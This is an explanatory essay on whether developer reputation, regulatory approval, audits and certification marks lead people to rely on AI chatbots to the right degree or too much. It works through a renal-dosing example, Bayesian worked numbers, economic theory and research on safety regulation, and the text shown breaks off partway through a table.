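# Trusting AI products because of who made, approved or certified them

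## What it means to trust an AI product because of who stands behind it

Few people who use an AI product can test whether it is safe or accurate. Most judge it by the company that made it, the regulator that allowed it onto the market, a certificate on its website, or a vague belief that somebody must have checked it. Each of these is an institutional proxy, meaning an institution's name, verdict or assumed oversight that a person uses in place of evidence about how the product behaves. People have long bought medicines and electrical goods this way. Researchers disagree about whether more such proxies would bring people's use of AI closer to the level the products deserve or push it above that level. They disagree in particular about audits (examinations of a product or organisation against stated criteria) and certification (a body's formal statement that a product or organisation has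 met a published standard).

Suppose a man of 74 with weak kidneys takes six medicines and his doctor has just added a seventh. He asks a chatbot how much of it he should take. It gives a dose in milligrams and a short, sensible-sounding explanation. He doesn't know how to work out the right dose himself, which for many drugs depends on how well the kidneys clear them. Unless he phones a pharmacist, almost his only reason to trust the answer is that he has heard of the company behind the chatbot.

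Many people are in a position like his. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults for Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 34% said they use chatbots for at least one health reason, and 22% said they do so for information about treatments. The health research organisation KFF (2026) found that 44% of adults were not confident they could tell true from false in a chatbot's health information. Of the health users in Pew's survey, 95% called the information at least somewhat helpful, but someone who cannot tell a right dose from a wrong one may find either helpful.

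Chatbots differ greatly in how well they answer this kind of question. In *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, a study that used real data from elderly patients, their scores ranged from −19.0% to 95.2%. Quality fell as kidney function worsened and as the number of medicines rose, so the man with seven medicines would probably get a worse answer than someone taking fewer. Quality hardly changed when the researchers repeated the queries at a later date, so asking twice would be a poor check. Tools for professionals can also make mistakes. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes errors by OpenEvidence, including a dangerously high dose. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reported on a lawsuit against OpenAI over the death of a user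 who, her family alleges, had cut her epilepsy medication with ChatGPT's coaching.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a user's willingness to risk harm from a product because they expect it to work as it should. It is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does, such as following the product's advice or handing it a task. The usual source for this distinction is *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, and places it between a person's beliefs about a machine and the intention to use it. Workload, time pressure and self-confidence can then affect whether the person acts on that intention. A man with a new prescription may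 distrust a chatbot's advice but follow it anyway because it is midnight and the pharmacy is shut.

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) compared how much people said they trusted an AI system with how often they followed it. They asked 300 people online to imagine working in a university's student support office and to judge whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. An AI system gave a prediction for each student, and the researchers deliberately made four of the predictions wrong. The trust participants later reported correlated only weakly with how often they had followed the system. A survey in which a label raises trust is therefore weak evidence that the label changes what people do.

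A product's trustworthiness is how well it actually behaves on the matter for which someone relies on it. Reliance is calibrated when a person relies on the product as much as its behaviour warrants. Relying on it more than that is overreliance, and relying on it less is underreliance. As an example of overreliance, Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of underreliance is that some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

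Two refinements in the same review matter for products as general as chatbots. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in capability. Someone who trusts a very good product and a very bad one about equally has poor resolution, even if their average level of trust is right. Functional specificity is whether a person trusts particular functions or the system as a whole. For example, the man could reasonably trust a chatbot to explain what his new drug is for but not to tell him what dose to take.

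Users can't be expected to judge exactly how far to trust each answer. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (2026) points out that a person who could always tell when the system was wrong might not need it. A more modest aim is for users to have a sense of which products and questions call for a check, and to keep some vigilance, which is how closely they watch for errors and check what the product says. A user can be both trusting and vigilant. In one experiment that Lee and See recount, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

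### Goods whose quality stays hidden

The man's difficulty arises with what economists call credence goods, whose quality a buyer may be unable to judge even after use. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added this category to search goods, such as clothes, which a shopper can inspect before paying, and experience goods, such as wine, which a buyer can judge only by trying them. Their typical example was repair work. A driver whose car runs again does not know whether the mechanic replaced only the part that had failed or several that had not.

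Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) explain in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that the term has since split into two senses. In the first, buyers do not know what they need but can tell afterwards whether they are better off. In the second, they know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it, as with tuna from boats that use dolphin-friendly methods. A chatbot's answer about a dose partly fits both senses. The man does not know what dose he needs. If he takes the suggested dose and feels better, it may have been correct or larger than necessary. If he feels worse, the cause could be the illness or any of six other drugs. He could use the chatbot for a year and still learn little about whether its doses are right.

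The analogy is limited because the mechanic has looked at the engine and knows which repair it needs, and the economic models are mostly about whether he will cheat. The company behind a chatbot has not examined the man's kidneys, but it may know how often its product errs on questions like his, and it can choose how much of that to show. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) describes AI markets in which suppliers can advertise favourable scores on standard tests, called benchmarks, and under-report limitations and safety risks.

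Other credence markets have developed institutions to deal with the problem. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, mention warranties, which make a botched repair costly for the mechanic, and the separation of doctors from pharmacies, which removes the profit from overprescribing. These protect even buyers who know nothing about them, because they change the seller's incentives. A mark (any visible sign that a product has been approved, certified or declared compliant, such as a label, seal or logo) may also discipline sellers, but it changes what the buyer believes as well. Whether that change is for the better depends on what the mark is based on.

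### When a proxy is a good reason

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, assume that trusting an AI system always means trusting it to keep to a particular "contract", such as giving correct diagnoses or protecting personal data. A system can be trustworthy under one contract but not another. They consider trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness under the contract in question causes it. To test this, they propose making the system worse at that task, at least in thought, and seeing whether the user's trust would fall.

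Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model because its interface looks good. A company with a large budget may build both a good model and a good-looking interface, so the two go together. But if the user's trust comes from the interface, damaging the model would not reduce it. That makes the trust unwarranted, even if the model is excellent and never fails the user.

Warranted trust can be intrinsic or extrinsic. Intrinsic trust arises when the user can follow the system's reasoning and finds that it matches their own idea of good reasoning. The man with the new prescription has little basis for this kind of trust because he doesn't know what good reasoning about renal dosing looks like. Extrinsic trust rests on how the system behaves, as shown by test results, its record in use, or the judgement of experts who have examined it. Jacovi and colleagues compare it to trusting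 a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses, or one from a prestigious institute known for rigorous examinations.

A doctor's record and diploma are both extrinsic grounds for trust, but the record is direct evidence of the doctor's behaviour, while the diploma is someone else's summary of evidence the patient never sees. Institutional proxies are like the diploma, so the evaluation has to be trustworthy as well as the product. For a regulator or certifier, the test is whether the institution would have refused or withdrawn its mark if the product had given worse doses, and whether the user would have noticed. If the answer to either question is no, the user's trust does not depend on the quality of the doses.

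### Four proxies

The developer's reputation is the most readily available proxy. *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026) treats a trademark as information about a product's source. Knowing the source helps when customers find out about bad quality and go elsewhere, but with credence goods they often do not find out. Dulleck and colleagues tested this with 936 people who played buyers and sellers in a laboratory market where only the sellers knew whether a buyer needed high or low quality. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had little effect on how well the market worked, while making sellers liable for supplying sufficient quality had a large effect. Each buyer knew only their own history with a seller, whereas journalists and researchers publicly test a well-known AI company's products, so the company's name probably carries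 more information than a laboratory seller's did. But that information may be about a different task from the one the user needs done. A company can earn its reputation with software that writes good code, and users may then trust its products on drug doses too.

A regulator's approval is a public authority's permission to sell a product, given after the authority has reviewed evidence. How strongly the approval supports trust in the product depends on how much evidence the authority requires and on the approval's scope, meaning the properties, uses and product version it covers. The approval gives a user no reason to trust a chatbot's answer to a question outside that scope, and the answer may not show that the question was outside it.

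A user who relies on a certificate or label has to decide whether to trust the issuer, rather than judge the product directly. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed prototype AI labels to 16 people, most of whom worked with AI or in software. The credibility of the labelling authority was among the strongest influences on participants' trust, and they disagreed about whether makers should certify their own products or leave it to a third party. It is hard for users to tell which has happened, because a self-declaration, a maker's own statement that its product meets the rules, can result in a logo much like one awarded after months of testing by an outside body.

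A user may simply assume that someone has checked an AI product, without relying on any name, document or logo. The same assumption applies to every product, so it cannot help anyone choose between a sound chatbot and a faulty one. It could still be true if the law keeps unsafe products off the market, but then the protection comes from the law, and the user is guessing at what the law requires.

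### How far a mark should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for updating a belief on new evidence, shows what a mark is worth. In terms of odds it reads:

odds that a marked product is sound = odds before seeing the mark × (chance that a sound product has the mark ÷ chance that a faulty product has it)

Suppose that 80 of 100 medical chatbots are sound, meaning that the doses they give are reliable enough to use, and 20 are faulty. Every maker applies for certification, and the test passes 95% of the sound products and 30% of the faulty ones. The certification mark therefore goes to 76 sound products and 6 faulty ones. Seeing the mark on a product raises the probability that it is sound from 80% to 93% (76 in 82).

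Two changes to this example make the mark a bad sign. First, only 40% of the makers of sound products apply, perhaps because their names already sell the product, while 80% of the makers of faulty ones do. Second, the test is lax, passing 95% of the sound products submitted and 90% of the faulty ones. On average, 30.4 sound products and 14.4 faulty ones now get the mark. A marked product therefore has only a 68% chance of being sound, compared with 80% for a chatbot picked at random from the whole hundred and 90% for one without the mark. When a mark is easy to get, worse sellers tend to seek it more eagerly than better ones. This is called adverse selection, and it has occurred with real website seals.

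It helps to change one thing at a time.

| Who applies | Test | Marked products that are sound | Unmarked products that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All makers | Strict (passes 95% of sound, 30% of faulty) | 93% | 22% |
| 40% of sound makers, 80% of faulty | Strict | 86% | 77% |
| All makers | Lax (passes 95% of sound, 90% of faulty) | 81% | 67% |
| 40% of sound makers, 80% of faulty | Lax | 68% | 90% |

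A lax test alone makes the mark nearly worthless, but does not turn it into a warning. If makers of faulty products apply more often than makers of sound ones, that alone only weakens the mark. With the strict test, they would have to apply more than about 3.2 times as often (95 ÷ 30) before the mark became a warning, compared with 1.06 times with the lax test. The logo is the same in all four rows, and users cannot tell from it what the pass rates were or who applied.

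Even when the test is strict and every company applies, a mark can be worthless to a user if it covers the wrong thing. Suppose the certificate covers privacy, and the auditors have confirmed that the company stores health data securely and does not sell it. If chatbots with reliable doses and chatbots with unreliable ones pass that audit equally often, the ratio in the formula is 1, and the man's confidence in his dose should stay at 80%. A company that is careful with data may also be careful with medicine. If 66% of the sound products and 60% of the faulty ones passed the privacy audit, the mark would raise his confidence to 81%. Under Bayes' rule he can count that extra point, just as he could count an attractive interface if sound products had one more often. By the standard of Jacovi and colleagues, the extra confidence is unwarranted, since the company would keep its privacy certificate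 even if its doses got worse. The two approaches hardly differ here in practice, because the privacy mark should leave his belief about the dose almost unchanged under either.

### Calibrating and inflating

How far the man should rely on a 93% chance that the product is not faulty depends on what is at stake. Suppose, for simplicity, that a faulty product would give him a harmful dose and that a pharmacist would always catch it. Skipping the phone call then makes sense only if the harm, multiplied by the 7% chance that the product is faulty, is smaller than the trouble of calling, so the harm can be at most about 14 times as bad as the call. An overdose is far worse than that, so even the honest, strict mark does not justify taking the dose unchecked. It might well justify relying on the same chatbot for a question where a mistake would waste a few minutes of his time.

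A mark calibrates reliance when it brings people's reliance on a product closer to what the product's behaviour warrants, whether that means relying on it more or less. It inflates reliance when it pushes reliance above that level. Suppose the man's confidence rises from 80% to 93% when he sees a logo, and he acts accordingly. If the test is strict and every maker applies, the logo has calibrated his reliance. If the test is lax and makers of faulty products are eager to apply, his confidence is 25 points too high. If the logo is about privacy, it is about 13 points too high. His reaction is the same in each case, so a study that finds only that a label raised trust cannot show whether the label calibrated reliance or inflated it.

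A timid user whose confidence rises from 70% to 99% because of the strict mark ends up closer to the right figure but above it, and the excess does harm if it leads him to skip a check he needed. A missing mark is also evidence. In the table's first row, only 22% of products without a mark are sound, so a user who never notices that a logo is missing gets at most half the benefit.

Knowles and Richards, among others, argue that ordinary users do best to trust AI through institutions, because regulators and auditors can check what users cannot. A rival view is that approval and certification make people careless, since users who see a seal stop watching for errors and assume it covers more than it does. A third view is that the effect depends on what information the label gives, so a label with the tested use and the error rate might help users rely on the product to the right degree, while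 a bare seal would lead them to rely on it too much.

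## The case for letting institutions do the checking

Most research on trust in AI assumes a person who knowingly uses one system and wants to know how far to trust it. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that this leaves out most of the public. Companies build AI into services that people can hardly avoid, and people often don't notice it. They write that "the general public are not users of AI; they are subject to AI." Someone who never chose a system cannot punish its maker by giving it up, so public distrust puts little pressure on companies to improve.

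In the usual account of trust, a person forms a belief about how capable and well-intentioned a system is, decides whether to accept the risk, acts, and then watches what happens. Knowles and Richards think ordinary people have trouble at every stage. They lack the expertise to form the belief, don't know what the risks are, and often have no choice. The number of systems also keeps growing, so even a diligent person could not assess them all.

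The man asking about his seventh medicine is in a slightly different position because he chose his chatbot and could stop using it. But he can't judge the doses it gives, and that part of the argument applies fully to him.

### Trusting a system of rules

People in large societies already depend on many things they cannot inspect. In Lancaster University's *Someone to watch over AI and keep it honest*, Richards observes that the public rarely worries about food, aviation or medicines "because they trust there is a system which regulates these things". Knowles and Richards want the public to have the same kind of trust in "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the rules that AI companies have to follow and the means of enforcing them, rather than the companies themselves.

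Knowles and Richards base their account of institutions on sociologist Anthony Giddens's structuration theory. In this theory, rules shape what people do and last only because people keep acting on them. Giddens distinguished three dimensions of such a structure. Signification is its shared symbols, such as the white coat that identifies a doctor to patients. Legitimation is its norms, which stay credible when people see offenders punished. Domination is the power its members hold, such as a regulator's power to ban a product. Each can fail, as when a symbol stops informing people because it could mean anything, or companies break a norm so freely that it no longer counts as one. Knowles and Richards add that trust is stronger when the system itself limits the powerful than when everyone depends on their good will.

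The public sees little of how these institutions work and judges them by the people who represent them. Sociologists use the word "facework" for the way representatives build trust in an institution by visibly keeping to its rules. Knowles and Richards count a company or regulator publicly withdrawing a harmful AI system as good facework. Bad facework includes hiding a failure and displaying many certificates that companies have awarded themselves. A displayed certificate helps only "if it represents a genuine auditing process".

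Laws on product safety, discrimination and data protection already apply to AI in principle, but they are hard to enforce because outsiders can't easily find out what a system did or why. Knowles and Richards therefore want developers to keep standard records of a system's intended purpose and how they built and tested it, written so that external auditors can use them. Auditors would also need agreement on what counts as evidence of qualities such as fairness, and a record of past decisions to consult, as judges consult case law.

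Other researchers have compared such records to nutrition labels. Knowles and Richards doubt that the public could interpret them, and Knowles warns that they could become another set of terms and conditions that nobody reads. Knowles and Richards want regulators to weed out harmful systems so that people can trust whatever remains. Like a warranty, this would protect even people who never look at a label, so the case for institutional checking is wider than the case for marks.

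They reject, for the same reason, the idea that companies can win public trust by explaining how their systems work. They suggest that such explanations imply that each person has to judge the system for himself, which erodes trust in the institution that should be judging it. Even if the man could follow the formula behind his dose, he would not learn from it who had decided that the product was good enough to release. Knowles and Richards still want the public to be able to challenge AI, for instance through lawsuits, which would help to settle the norms. But they deduced from theory that explanations erode trust, and ran no experiment to test the claim. In *ACM Techbrief* (2024) they acknowledge that research on how technical mechanisms affect trust comes from "limited experimental contexts".

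### Why deferring can be rational

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it can be rational to believe something because an authority vouches for it. Suppose a pharmacist has good reasons to believe that a dose is right, and a patient has good reasons to believe that the pharmacist has them. Hardwig holds that the patient's belief about the dose is rational even though he has not seen the evidence and might not understand it if he did. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, since each of them could check a smaller share of what it knew.

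Hardwig goes further and says it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient whose doctors disagree should not read up a little and make his own diagnosis, because he would be replacing informed opinions with a cruder one. He may raise objections, but only someone with the training can tell whether they are good. Scientists defer in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

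Deferring to others gives someone a good reason to believe a claim only if the chain of trust ends with someone who has evidence for it. The man might trust a certifier who trusts a laboratory's report, which took its figures from the chatbot's maker. If the maker never tested doses for people with weak kidneys, nobody in the chain has a good reason to believe those doses are safe.

Hardwig also lists reasons a layman may refuse to defer. The expert may have a stake in the answer, may be lying, or may be covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to a layman than to another expert, who can ignore the motive and test the argument. Deference gives the layman no answer when the experts disagree or he cannot find out who they are. Hardwig's argument also depends on long study of a question improving the answer. An examiner who spends months on a chatbot deserves more deference than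 its users do only if the tests predict how it will behave when people use it.

### What happens when nobody can vouch

Expert examiners may also be good for the makers of good products. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof imagined a used-car market in which only the sellers know which cars are bad (the "lemons"). Suppose owners value their cars at anything from nothing to $2,000, spread evenly, and buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does. Every car should then sell, provided buyers have the money. But at a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so no sensible buyer pays $1,000. At $600, the average car for sale is worth only $450 to buyers. Nobody trades, because at any price the average car for sale is worth less to buyers than they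 would have to pay.

Akerlof counted this lost trade among the costs of dishonesty, on top of what cheated buyers lose. He named institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names, licences and certificates. He added that a certifier has to be credible, and that such institutions can gather power and misuse it.

An AI company that pays pharmacists to check the doses its chatbot gives bears a cost that a careless rival avoids, yet the two chatbots' answers may look equally good. Unless a credible outsider tells customers the difference, the careful company may never recover that cost. Akerlof's used-car market, however, collapses because buyers know how good the average car is and refuse to overpay. Many chatbot users don't know how good the average chatbot is. If they overrate it, the market can thrive even when the products are bad, and users will rely on them too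 much. Erlei and colleagues have since tested such a market in the laboratory, with AI systems for sale.

### What the argument needs

These arguments support trust in an institution only if it meets four conditions. It has to be competent enough to find the faults that matter. This is expensive for AI because examiners compete with AI companies for the same experts and computing hardware, as *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) points out. It has to be independent of the companies it examines, or Hardwig's grounds for refusing to defer apply. It needs sanctions, since makers could otherwise ignore a bad report. And somebody has to watch the examiner, because a user who cannot tell whether a dose is right also cannot judge an audit of doses.

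Alalawi and colleagues studied this last need with a mathematical model in which users decide whether to adopt an AI product, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. Members of each group tend to copy their most successful peers. In one set of runs, a regulator receives 4 units of funding whenever a user adopts a product, and enforcement costs it 0.5. If users cannot tell a diligent regulator from a lax one, both receive the 4 units and the lax one saves the 0.5. Regulators therefore stop enforcing the rules, and developers stop paying for safety, however large the fine for unsafe products, because nobody imposes it. Users then give up AI if unsafe products do them more harm than good, and otherwise keep using them.

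The outcome changes when users know each regulator's record and adopt AI only if its regulator has a good one. A lax regulator now earns nothing, while a diligent one overseeing safe developers keeps 3.5 units. Regulators therefore gain by enforcing the rules, and developers gain by making safe products, because the fine (1.5) exceeds the cost of safety (0.5). But when Alalawi and colleagues raised the cost of enforcement to 5 units, more than the regulator's funding, users' conditional trust no longer secured safe development. In some cases it reduced the use of AI that would have done people some good despite being unsafe.

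They also tried having governments reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. In some runs this produced an endless cycle. Enforcement made developers comply, regulators then had nobody to catch and enforced less, and unsafe products returned. Users kept trusting the products throughout the cycle, even when they were unsafe.

The version with discerning users assumes that regulators' records are public and accurate. To examine where users would get that information, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, added journalists and other commentators, who can either pay to investigate or save the money and guess. They concluded that good oversight depends on what it costs commentators to do the job well and what they gain by it. In their model, watching only the regulator does not always protect users. A user who correctly believes that the regulator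 is diligent may still adopt an unsafe product and be harmed before the regulator fines the maker. A fine would not undo an overdose, so where the harm is severe the examiner needs to act before the product goes on sale.

Knowles and Richards hope that institutions will let people live "both unconcerned and unharmed" by AI. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), a later modelling paper by an overlapping team, suggests that the public can't be entirely unconcerned. It treats trust as checking less often, and lets users and developers adapt to one another over repeated dealings. In the model, AI stayed safe and widely used when the penalty for an unsafe product exceeded the cost of making a safe one and checking was still easy enough for users to do now and then. In one set of simulations, developers kept their products safe when checking was easy. When it was harder, safety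 came and went in cycles. When it was harder still, users stopped checking, developers took advantage, and users eventually abandoned the technology.

This weakens the institutional view less than it may seem, because checking, for Bashir and colleagues, can mean looking up how regulators have audited a system, which is much easier than working out a dose. Also, in their simulations of users who learn by trial and error, even a small share of users who kept checking made unsafe development much less profitable. All these results follow from payoffs that the researchers chose, so they show which incentives could matter, but not how real regulators or patients behave.

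### Oversight that people only suppose exists

This argument justifies trust only in oversight that works, but many people may just assume that someone is in charge. Knowles and Richards agree that without real accountability there is "good reason for the public not to trust AI". They want governments to build the system first and expect trust to follow as people see it working. Their later review with Frens Kroeger, *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022), reports other researchers' concern that AI audits may promote unwarranted trust. It also finds that work on fairness and accountability in AI tends to treat distrust as the right attitude for now, because developers and regulators have not dealt with the potential harms.

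That explains when trust is justified, but it gives little assurance that people will wait until then to trust. Knowles and Richards themselves say that trust grows from what people see, such as displayed certificates and publicised punishments. A weak system can produce much of that for show. Governments may also promise too much. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, accuse the EU of overselling what its main AI law sets out to do.

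The argument is also stronger for aviation than for the chatbot. A plane crash makes the news, so the public has some chance of learning that oversight has failed. The effects of a harmful dose can easily be mistaken for the illness, so unless someone collects such cases and traces them to the chatbot, people could go on trusting the oversight long after it had stopped working.

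## The case that approval and certification make users careless

Critics argue that approval and certification can make users careless even when examiners do their job well. Suppose an honest examiner tests a chatbot, finds it better than most and awards it a logo. Some users who see the logo stop checking its advice with a pharmacist, and others assume that the logo covers things the examiner never tested. More users could then come to harm than before the logo was awarded.

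### Reading more into a mark than it covers

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that army officers who rated a man highly on one quality, such as physique, tended to rate him highly on others, such as intelligence. He called this the halo effect. Critics of certification marks expect users to judge products in a similar way, crediting a product with several good properties when an examiner has vouched for only one.

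Suppose a regulator has approved a program for spotting broken wrists on X-rays. A tired doctor who remembers only that the program is approved may also trust it when it finds nothing wrong with an elbow, even though the regulator's evidence was about wrists. The program could miss most broken elbows without giving the regulator any reason to withdraw its approval. The doctor's trust is understandable, because companies that do one thing well often do other things well, and a small logo has no room to list what the program was approved for.

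Users may also overrate how much protection a mark implies. The US law on child-resistant packaging, quoted in *Chasing red herrings*, requires packaging that is "significantly difficult" for children under five to open within a reasonable time, but accepts that some may still manage. Similarly, under the American standard for child-resistant cigarette lighters, testers give up to 200 young children two five-minute tries at a lighter, and a design can pass even if 15% of them get it to work. Yet Viscusi and Dalafave (2022), in *The broad impacts of disposable lighter safety regulations*, found a 1993 news headline that read "Lighters Required to Be Child-Proof", and an online shop was still advertising "Child Proof-Safety" lighters in 2022. When the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced the standard, its chair had tried to prevent this misunderstanding by warning parents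 that child-resistant features were "merely a second line of defense".

### Less care with a safer product

Being careful takes effort, so people who believe a danger has shrunk will usually be less careful. The economist Kip Viscusi argued in *The Lulling Effect* (1984) that this can cancel out the benefit of a safety rule. He studied a 1972 American rule that required child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other medicines. He examined whether the trend in child poisonings changed after the rule, both for aspirin and for painkillers the rule did not cover.

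Viscusi found no significant change for aspirin, and the trend for the other painkillers got worse. *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous*, a blog post that quotes his conclusion, gives the figures. In 1971 there were 1.1 painkiller poisonings for every 1,000 children under five, and by 1980 there were 1.5. Growing sales accounted for some of the rise, but 47% of it came from an unexplained upward shift that began in 1972. Viscusi estimated that there were 3,500 additional poisonings a year, which the blog post mistakes for deaths.

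Viscusi thought that parents had become less careful with all medicines. Some left the awkward caps off, and others believed the bottles were childproof and let children get nearer to them. Parents may also protect the whole medicine cabinet rather than each bottle. If so, a parent who stopped locking it because the aspirin had a safety cap also gave the child access to painkillers that had none. Poisoning rates alone cannot confirm this explanation, and Viscusi conceded in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* that he could not separate the safety-cap rule's exact contribution from other changes in behaviour.

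The caps look more effective when judged by deaths. According to the CDC, the US public health agency, deaths of children under five from aspirin and its substitutes fell from 58 in 1970 to 18 in 1978. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, but later estimates tried to allow for this. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), concluded in 1996 that child-resistant packaging had cut young children's deaths from prescription medicines by up to 45%. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a 2026 review, gives nearly the same figure. The CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* estimates that the packaging saved about 700 children, after allowing for the general decline in accidental child deaths and for changes in how much medicine people used. The CPSC administers the packaging law, so it has some interest in showing that the packaging works.

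Both sets of figures could be right, because Viscusi counted poisonings and Rodgers counted deaths. A stiff cap may slow a child down enough for a parent to arrive before the child has swallowed a fatal amount. Deaths from medicines with safety caps also can't show what happened with medicines that had none, where Viscusi thought the harm occurred. But if the caps saved hundreds of lives, his conclusion that the rule did more harm than good is hard to defend.

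Medicine safety caps are also a poor comparison for certification marks. A cap makes the product safer, which can offset some of the harm if users become less careful, whereas a logo on an unchanged chatbot adds no safety. Marks could be worse than caps in that respect. On the other hand, users may leave a cap off because it is hard to open, and a logo doesn't have that problem.

### Audits as rituals

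In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power doubts that many audits find out much. He describes an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, when it spread from finance to medicine, teaching and the environment. Auditors need something to measure, but for many organisations nobody can say exactly what success would be. Auditors therefore help define the measures, and the organisations arrange their work to score well on them. Power writes that effectiveness is "not so much verified as constructed around the audit process itself" (quoted in *In checking, we trust*, a 1997 review of the book in Times Higher Education). One of his examples is the official assessment of British university research, which rewarded articles in prestigious journals and so gave academics less reason to edit books, organise conferences or teach.

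Power's subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, describes audits that reassure people that somebody has checked, whether or not the check could have found a fault. An auditor may find it hard to define a safe chatbot, but can easily confirm that the company has a written risk policy and a safety committee that keeps minutes. The company could pass such an audit without anyone having tested whether the chatbot gives the right dose for a patient with weak kidneys. The objection is much weaker against an audit that does test doses, because experts can tell whether a dose is right more easily than they can judge a university.

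In *A Question of Trust* (2002), the book of her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill asked whether systems of accountability damage the trust they are meant to support. She explained her reasons more fully in a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?* Accountability, she says, should give institutions a reason to behave well and give the public evidence about which of them deserve trust. A system can do the first without giving the public that evidence. Doctors, for example, have to give patients consent forms that are often incomprehensible. The signature protects the doctor from liability, but the patient may trust the doctor less than after a short, honest explanation.

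O'Neill also points out that trust in institutions fell over the same decades in which accountability grew. This is weak evidence, since much else changed in that time. The fall was also measured by opinion polls, and she argues in the same lecture that polls record attitudes which can "float free of evidence". Her worry also differs from that of the other critics. The doctors in her example are probably trustworthy, so a patient who turns away from them because of the paperwork is relying on them too little. She wants to reform audits rather than abolish them, so that they produce evidence that people without expertise can use. She thinks audits that encourage trust in the untrustworthy are not worth having.

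### A certificate as a shield

A warranty makes a company pay when its product is faulty, but a certificate may reduce what the fault costs the company. If a chatbot recommends a harmful dose, its maker can show the certificate to a court or a journalist as proof that it took proper care. Critics call the use of weak audits for this purpose audit-washing. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu applied the term to AI in the title of a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*.

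Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, argue that current approaches to auditing AI can be "actively harmful". They think a company's audit of itself easily turns into "safety-washing", and that standards written by the industry lack credibility. They prefer outside audits, but only against credible standards. *Fairness Audits as Theater* (2026), a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes audits of whether AI treats groups fairly as "legitimation theater" that risks creating a false sense that the problem is solved.

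The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much. The law is an example of an audit rule achieving little, but it does not show that audits protect companies. To prove that, critics would need cases in which a court, a regulator or the public went easier on a company because it had passed an audit.

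### Danger or waste

Only some of these problems would make people rely on AI more than they should. The halo effect would, because users trust the product with tasks that nobody examined it for. Being less careful would too, but only where users reduce their care by more than the product's quality justifies.

A ritual audit wastes the auditor's fee and the staff's time, but it doesn't affect how much users rely on the product unless they hear about it. If the company advertises the audit with a logo on its website, users may rely on the product too much. The paperwork O'Neill describes also wastes money, and may leave people relying too little on good professionals. Audit-washing can do harm even if users don't change their behaviour. If a certificate protects the maker from blame, the maker has less reason to fix the product. As the product gets worse, a level of reliance that was about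 right becomes too high.

### When less care is justified

Defenders of marks reply that taking less care is sometimes the right response to a safer product. Cigarette lighters are a good example, and much of the evidence comes from Viscusi himself. BIC worried that its new child-resistant lighters might have the same problem as the medicine caps, so it commissioned a field test in 200 households with young children. *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions* (Viscusi and Cavallo, 1994) reported the results.

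Viscusi and Dalafave recount that the parents' sense of the danger from lighters fell by 38% and their concern with safety by 37%, and that 48% believed parents would be less careful about where they left child-resistant lighters. But only 5% of the children could work the new lighter, while 38% could work an ordinary one. Viscusi and Cavallo found no clear evidence that the parents had overrated the improvement, and predicted that the design would prevent many more injuries than the lost care would cause. Viscusi and Dalafave later estimated, using the trend among adults for comparison, that the CPSC's standard, which took effect in 1994, had cut lighter injuries to children under five by 71%.

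Whether the same reply works for a chatbot depends on how much better the certified product is and how much less its users check its answers. Suppose that before certification, 10 of every 1,000 doses the chatbot gives are harmful, users check 60% of doses by phoning a pharmacist who always catches the error, and taking a harmful dose is as bad as making 200 phone calls. For every 1,000 answers, users then take 4 harmful doses, which are as bad as 800 calls, and make 600 real calls, so the total burden is equivalent to 1,400 calls. Now suppose the chatbot gets a certificate and users check only 30% of its doses.

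| Situation | Harmful doses given per 1,000 answers | Share checked | Harmful doses taken | Total cost, in phone calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 10 | 60% | 4.0 | 1,400 |
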